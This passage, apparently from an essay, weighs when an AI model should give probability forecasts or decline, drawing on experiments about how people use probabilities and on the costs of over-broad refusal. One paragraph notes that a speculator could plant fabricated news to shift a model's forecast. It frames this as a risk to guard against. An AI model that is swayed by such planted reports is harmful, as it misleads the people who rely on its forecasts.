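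Limiting how people use forecasts keeps more of their benefits than refusing to make them at all. A college can use a student's risk of dropping out to offer support, and the student loses little if the forecast is wrong. A patient who privately asks about their own chance of relapse will bear the consequences of acting on the answer themselves. A prison service can use a forecast of how many of 1,000 released prisoners will reoffend to plan places on a support programme, without treating any of them differently. A model has much better reason to refuse when someone asks for a stranger's risk of committing a crime.

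### Forecasts that help someone do harm

Forecasts improve the decisions of people with bad intentions as well as good ones. A thief would like to know when a warehouse is likely to be unguarded, for the same reason that the charity wants to know about a strike. How much the forecast helps depends on what the thief could have found out without it. An hour-by-hour forecast of when a particular gate will be unwatched could help a great deal, whereas the chance of a strike by March would add little because local newspapers probably discuss it already.

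A developer can set a threshold for refusal by weighing a forecast's benefit to honest users against the damage it would help wrongdoers do. Suppose a forecast saves each honest user $7,000, as in the dock dispute, and would enable a wrongdoer to do $10 million more damage. Answering then does more harm than good if more than about 1 in 1,400 of the people who ask are wrongdoers. If the forecast added only $10,000 to the damage, answering would be right even if two in five of the people who ask were wrongdoers. A developer can only guess at these figures, but the comparison shows why a rule against answering any question about port security would be too broad.

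Giving the forecast privately doesn't prevent harm, since a thief prefers a private answer. A public warning that the gate is vulnerable at least allows the port to guard it. Limiting the detail is usually better than declining to predict. A model could give anyone the monthly chance of a disruption and reserve the hourly forecast for security staff whose identity the port has confirmed.

Financial markets give people another reason to seek forecasts that benefit no one else. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, people trade claims to future corn. If only one person knows that the better of two possible harvests is coming, they can raise their later consumption from 200 units to about 333, at the expense of the people they trade with. If everyone learns this, prices change but each person still consumes 200 units. Hirshleifer adds that anyone who has secretly bought using such knowledge then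 has every incentive to publicise it.

Publicising a forecast of a bank run can cause the run, whereas publicising true news about a harvest does not change the harvest. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bank suffers a run, and costs 10 cents while the chance of a run is 10%. A speculator buys thousands of contracts and then publishes a forecast of 90%. By the formula above, the chance rises to 82%, so each contract is worth 82 cents. The forecast would also look reasonably accurate afterwards.

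A model that privately gives the speculator an honest 10% contributes little to this scheme. It would contribute more if it wrote a convincing public case for 90%, but it can refuse to do that and still answer the original question. A company that publishes its model's forecasts can release them to everyone at the same time and forbid its staff to trade on them beforehand. It also needs to check the news its model relies on, because a speculator could plant a false report to move the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues found that a model may treat fabricated articles as true.

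## How do people act on a probability, and how on a refusal?

The calculations about the dock strike assume that the charity compares the model's probability with its 25% threshold and acts on the result, but few people decide this way. In experiments, probabilities still improve people's decisions, though by less than the calculations suggest, and people sometimes misread the probabilities. There is much less evidence about what people do when a model declines.

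### Salting the roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported in 2012 that people make better weather decisions when they receive probabilities, as Grounds notes in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, which Joslyn supervised, describes three experiments in which students faced the same kind of choice as the charity. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company. Every night they could spread salt for $1,000, or do nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost-loss model, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 1/6, or about 17%. They made 120 of these decisions and could earn a few real dollars by doing well.

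In the first experiment, every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw the chance of freezing or a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. For students who started with the more accurate forecasts, the table shows how much more their choices would cost on average than the best possible choices.

| Added to the temperature forecast | Extra cost per night, accurate forecasts | Extra cost per night, less accurate forecasts |
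|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 |
| Advice to salt or not | $127 | $459 |
| "20% chance" of freezing | $91 | $355 |
| Freezing on "20 out of 100 days like this" | $89 | $320 |

The probabilities removed about a third of the extra cost. The advice made no significant difference, although anyone who followed it every night would have had no extra cost. With the accurate forecasts, it didn't freeze on nearly 60% of the nights when the advice was to apply salt, and students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice, but this neither increased trust nor improved the average decision.

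Students who saw probabilities still made poor use of them. Only 2 of 155 described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who reported a cut-off put it at about 27% to 31% on average, well above the correct 17%. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw probabilities salted less often than those who didn't. Even with the accurate forecasts, their choices cost about $1,015 a night, slightly more than the $1,000 they would have paid by salting every night. The charity could make the same mistake if it heard "30%", thought a strike was unlikely, and forgot that its threshold was 25%.

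In the third experiment, students who saw both a probability and the advice did better than students who saw only the temperature. Their choices cost $1,034 to $1,054 a night, compared with $1,121. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but this experiment had no group that saw a probability without advice, so it can't show how much the advice added.

Early experience mattered too. When students started with the less accurate forecasts, those who saw probabilities did not do significantly better than those who didn't, even after the forecasts improved. If a chatbot's first forecasts are poor, better ones may therefore do little to help the same users later.

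### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

A company might have its chatbot decline to predict because it fears users will distrust an adviser who admits uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, with 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not penalize advisers for giving a range or a numerical probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. However, people disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

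These results suggest that people will respond better to "There is a 60% chance of a strike" than to "I'm not sure, but maybe 60%", although both give the same forecast. They also suggest that a company has little reason to avoid percentages for fear of losing users' trust.

In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...?*, measured whether people follow uncertain advice. In several of the studies, people predicted the total score of a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 points. Some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were more inclined to use the adviser's forecast instead of their own when the adviser's included a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

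The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good. A range can therefore make a poor forecast more persuasive, which is a reason to check a model's accuracy before working on how it presents its forecasts. People also react to confidence differently. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain.

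### Good and bad help from a language model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a chatbot makes people's forecasts more accurate. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to predict six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month. Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model instructed to give no forecasts.

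The table gives the errors in a standard unit, the spread of the control group's errors on each question. Lower is better.

| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Poor adviser | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| No forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

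Across all six questions, the poor adviser seemed to help as much as the good one, but the good adviser helped more without the question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people in the other two groups gave answers to that question that were far too low, possibly because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price. The poor adviser's users did better on it because they gave higher numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, but their explanation is plausible.

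A forecast is not always better than none. When asked directly, the poor adviser overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, and its users were barely more accurate than the control group on that question and less accurate on the exchange rate of the rouble. The last column is more worrying for a chatbot with many users, because it shows that the median forecast of the poor adviser's users was nearly twice as far off as the control group's, even though their average error was lower. A likely reason is that the poor adviser prevented some wild guesses but pulled many people in the same wrong direction.

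The control group's chatbot was a weaker model and was also told not to forecast, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from declining. The experiment also measured only how accurate people's forecasts were, not whether people made better decisions with them.

### How users read a model's stated confidence

Recent studies mostly concern a model's confidence that its answer is right, not the probability it gives to a future event. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain. The effect was small, with people's confidence rising from about 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

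Stated confidence does not necessarily help people catch mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted a system's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. The cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them, so their own judgment was no better. In other work the paper reviews, hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

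These findings are less discouraging for forecasts. Someone who hears "I'm 60% sure the answer is Paris" still has to decide whether to believe it, and may have no other answer. The charity can use a 60% chance of a strike directly to decide whether to reroute, without first deciding whether to believe a strike will happen.

But showing uncertainty can discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways to show how uncertain a model was about its answer. People agreed with the AI more often when the display marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or pieces of words). They clicked fewer links and searched the web less when it marked uncertainty on the relations stated in the answer. A charity that gets a careful-looking probability might likewise skip a phone call to the port that would have revealed a new pay offer.

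A published track record might help more than any wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also covers work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people had observed affected whether they accepted an AI system's answers more than its stated confidence did.

### Election odds and turnout

The best experimental evidence that probabilities can mislead people comes from elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Each person saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, the equivalent chance of winning, or both. The table shows the average replies when the candidate was well ahead.

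| Forecast shown | Expected share of the vote (forecast: 55%) | Stated chance of winning (forecast: 87%) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw only the chance of winning expected much too large a victory. Across all the races, about 9% of them gave a vote share within a point of the probability they had just read. A user could misread a strike forecast in the same way and take "60%" to mean that 60% of the union's members had voted to strike. But people who saw the probability underestimated the candidate's chance of winning by only 17 points, compared with 27 points for those who saw the vote share.

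Westwood and colleagues then had 1,171 people play a voting game. Voting cost $1, and each player won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it did not. Before deciding, players saw their team's share of the vote and its chance of winning, both set at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect.

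The players who stopped voting may have chosen sensibly. A deciding vote was worth $4, so a player who cared only about money should have paid $1 to vote only if the chance of casting it was above 25%. The chance is rarely that high, so most players would have done better not to vote. But in a real election, a forecast that keeps the favourite's supporters at home can change the result. Westwood and colleagues think this may have mattered in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points. The game can't establish that, since real voters also have a sense of duty and know far more about the candidates.

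People can also react quickly to a wrong forecast. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, because its model had mishandled partial vote counts. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose.

Election questions are among the better ones for an AI model to decline, at least in public. Few voters have a decision that depends on the odds in the way the charity's does. Election forecasts are also hard to test for accuracy. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to provide enough data. A private forecast could still help a campaign decide where to spend its money.

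### Reassurance in L'Aquila

In L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, officials reassured people instead of giving them a small probability of a large earthquake. By the end of March 2009, people there had felt small tremors for months. On 31 March, members of Italy's commission on major risks met in the city. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, said the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that a run of small tremors makes a large earthquake less likely, and such a run can make one more likely.

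On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Some survivors said their families usually went outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in that night because of the reassurance. A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two, and Italy's highest court upheld that ruling in 2015.

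Given a probability, people could have made different choices depending on their situation. Even when tremors make a large earthquake a hundred times more likely than usual, the chance on any one day is generally below 1%. If it was 0.1%, an order to evacuate the city would be a false alarm 999 times in 1,000, and officials could reasonably decide against it. A family in an old stone house might still decide to spend a night in the car, because doing so is little trouble. Telling everyone there was "no danger" hid this difference.

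After the earthquake, the Italian government set up an international commission, which recommended in 2011 that authorities regularly inform the public about short-term earthquake probabilities. In 2014 the seismologists Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers objected that preparedness should not rise and fall from day to day or week to week. Their concern is serious, because strong buildings protect people from earthquakes that come without warning, while a daily forecast does not. Thomas Jordan, the commission's chair, and several colleagues replied that short-term forecasts could add to long-term preparation without replacing it.

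Nobody can know whether publishing a probability of 0.1% would have saved lives in L'Aquila. LeClerc's students took too few precautions when the chance of freezing was only slightly above their threshold, and residents might similarly have found 0.1% reassuring. Adding that the risk was a hundred times higher than usual would have made this reaction less likely, though it might also have alarmed people in safe buildings.

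### What happens after a refusal

If a model declines to forecast the dock strike, the charity might use the base rate, guess, or ask someone else. By the earlier figures, it would lose more per dispute than with the 60%/10% forecast: 7 more if it used the base rate, 12 more if it guessed 40%, and 9 more if it trusted the badly calibrated forecaster.

The harm from a refusal therefore depends on how often people do each of these things, which none of the experiments above measured. LeClerc's students always had at least a temperature forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues' control group came closest to facing a refusal, but they did not report whether its members guessed, looked up past figures or consulted another source.

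Records of conversations with chatbots cannot settle the question either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records show what users say next but little about what users believe or decide. A user who closes the window after "I cannot predict the future" may then look up the record of past strikes or ask a confident colleague. Some users may take a refusal as reassurance, and others as a warning.

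A modified version of the road-salting game could measure this. The same model would give one group a probability and tell a second group that it could not predict the weather. A third group would get no reply from the model but could look up how often it had frozen on similar nights. If the researchers let all three groups consult other sources and recorded which ones they used, they could compare people's decisions after a refusal with their decisions after a probability or without a chatbot.

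### What a useful answer contains

If the union's members have voted to authorise a strike, the model could tell the charity:

"The chance of a strike is about 60% as of 10 December. Strikes followed 20 of 100 similar disputes overall, and 12 of the 20 in which members had voted to authorise one. The vote is the main reason this estimate is above 20%. If there was no vote, the estimate falls to 10%, and a signed settlement would bring it close to zero. Rerouting is worth it if it costs less than 60% of the loss it would prevent if there is a strike."

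The evidence is strongest for giving the number. Students in LeClerc's experiment made better decisions with one, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people do not think less of an adviser for expressing uncertainty in numbers. A frequency such as "12 of 20 similar disputes" worked about as well as a percentage in LeClerc's experiment. It also makes clear what the 60% refers to, so a reader is less likely to mistake the 60% for the result of the union's ballot. Unlike "60%" alone, the base rate shows how unusual the present situation is.

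These experiments did not test whether it helps to include the date or what would change the forecast, so the case for including them rests on reasoning. A reader who finds the answer in January can see from the date that it is a month old. If the charity then learns that there was no vote, it can change the figure to 10% without asking again.

Reasons need more care. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving the decisions they make with it. So the reasons should be facts the charity can check, such as the date of the vote, rather than a long argument that merely sounds convincing.

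Nearly all of LeClerc's students failed to weigh the cost of acting against the loss, and the last sentence of the reply addresses that mistake. It gives the charity the comparison to make, but the charity has to supply the costs. LeClerc's third experiment gives some support for adding guidance to a probability, but it didn't test this wording, so a developer should test it on users before relying on it.
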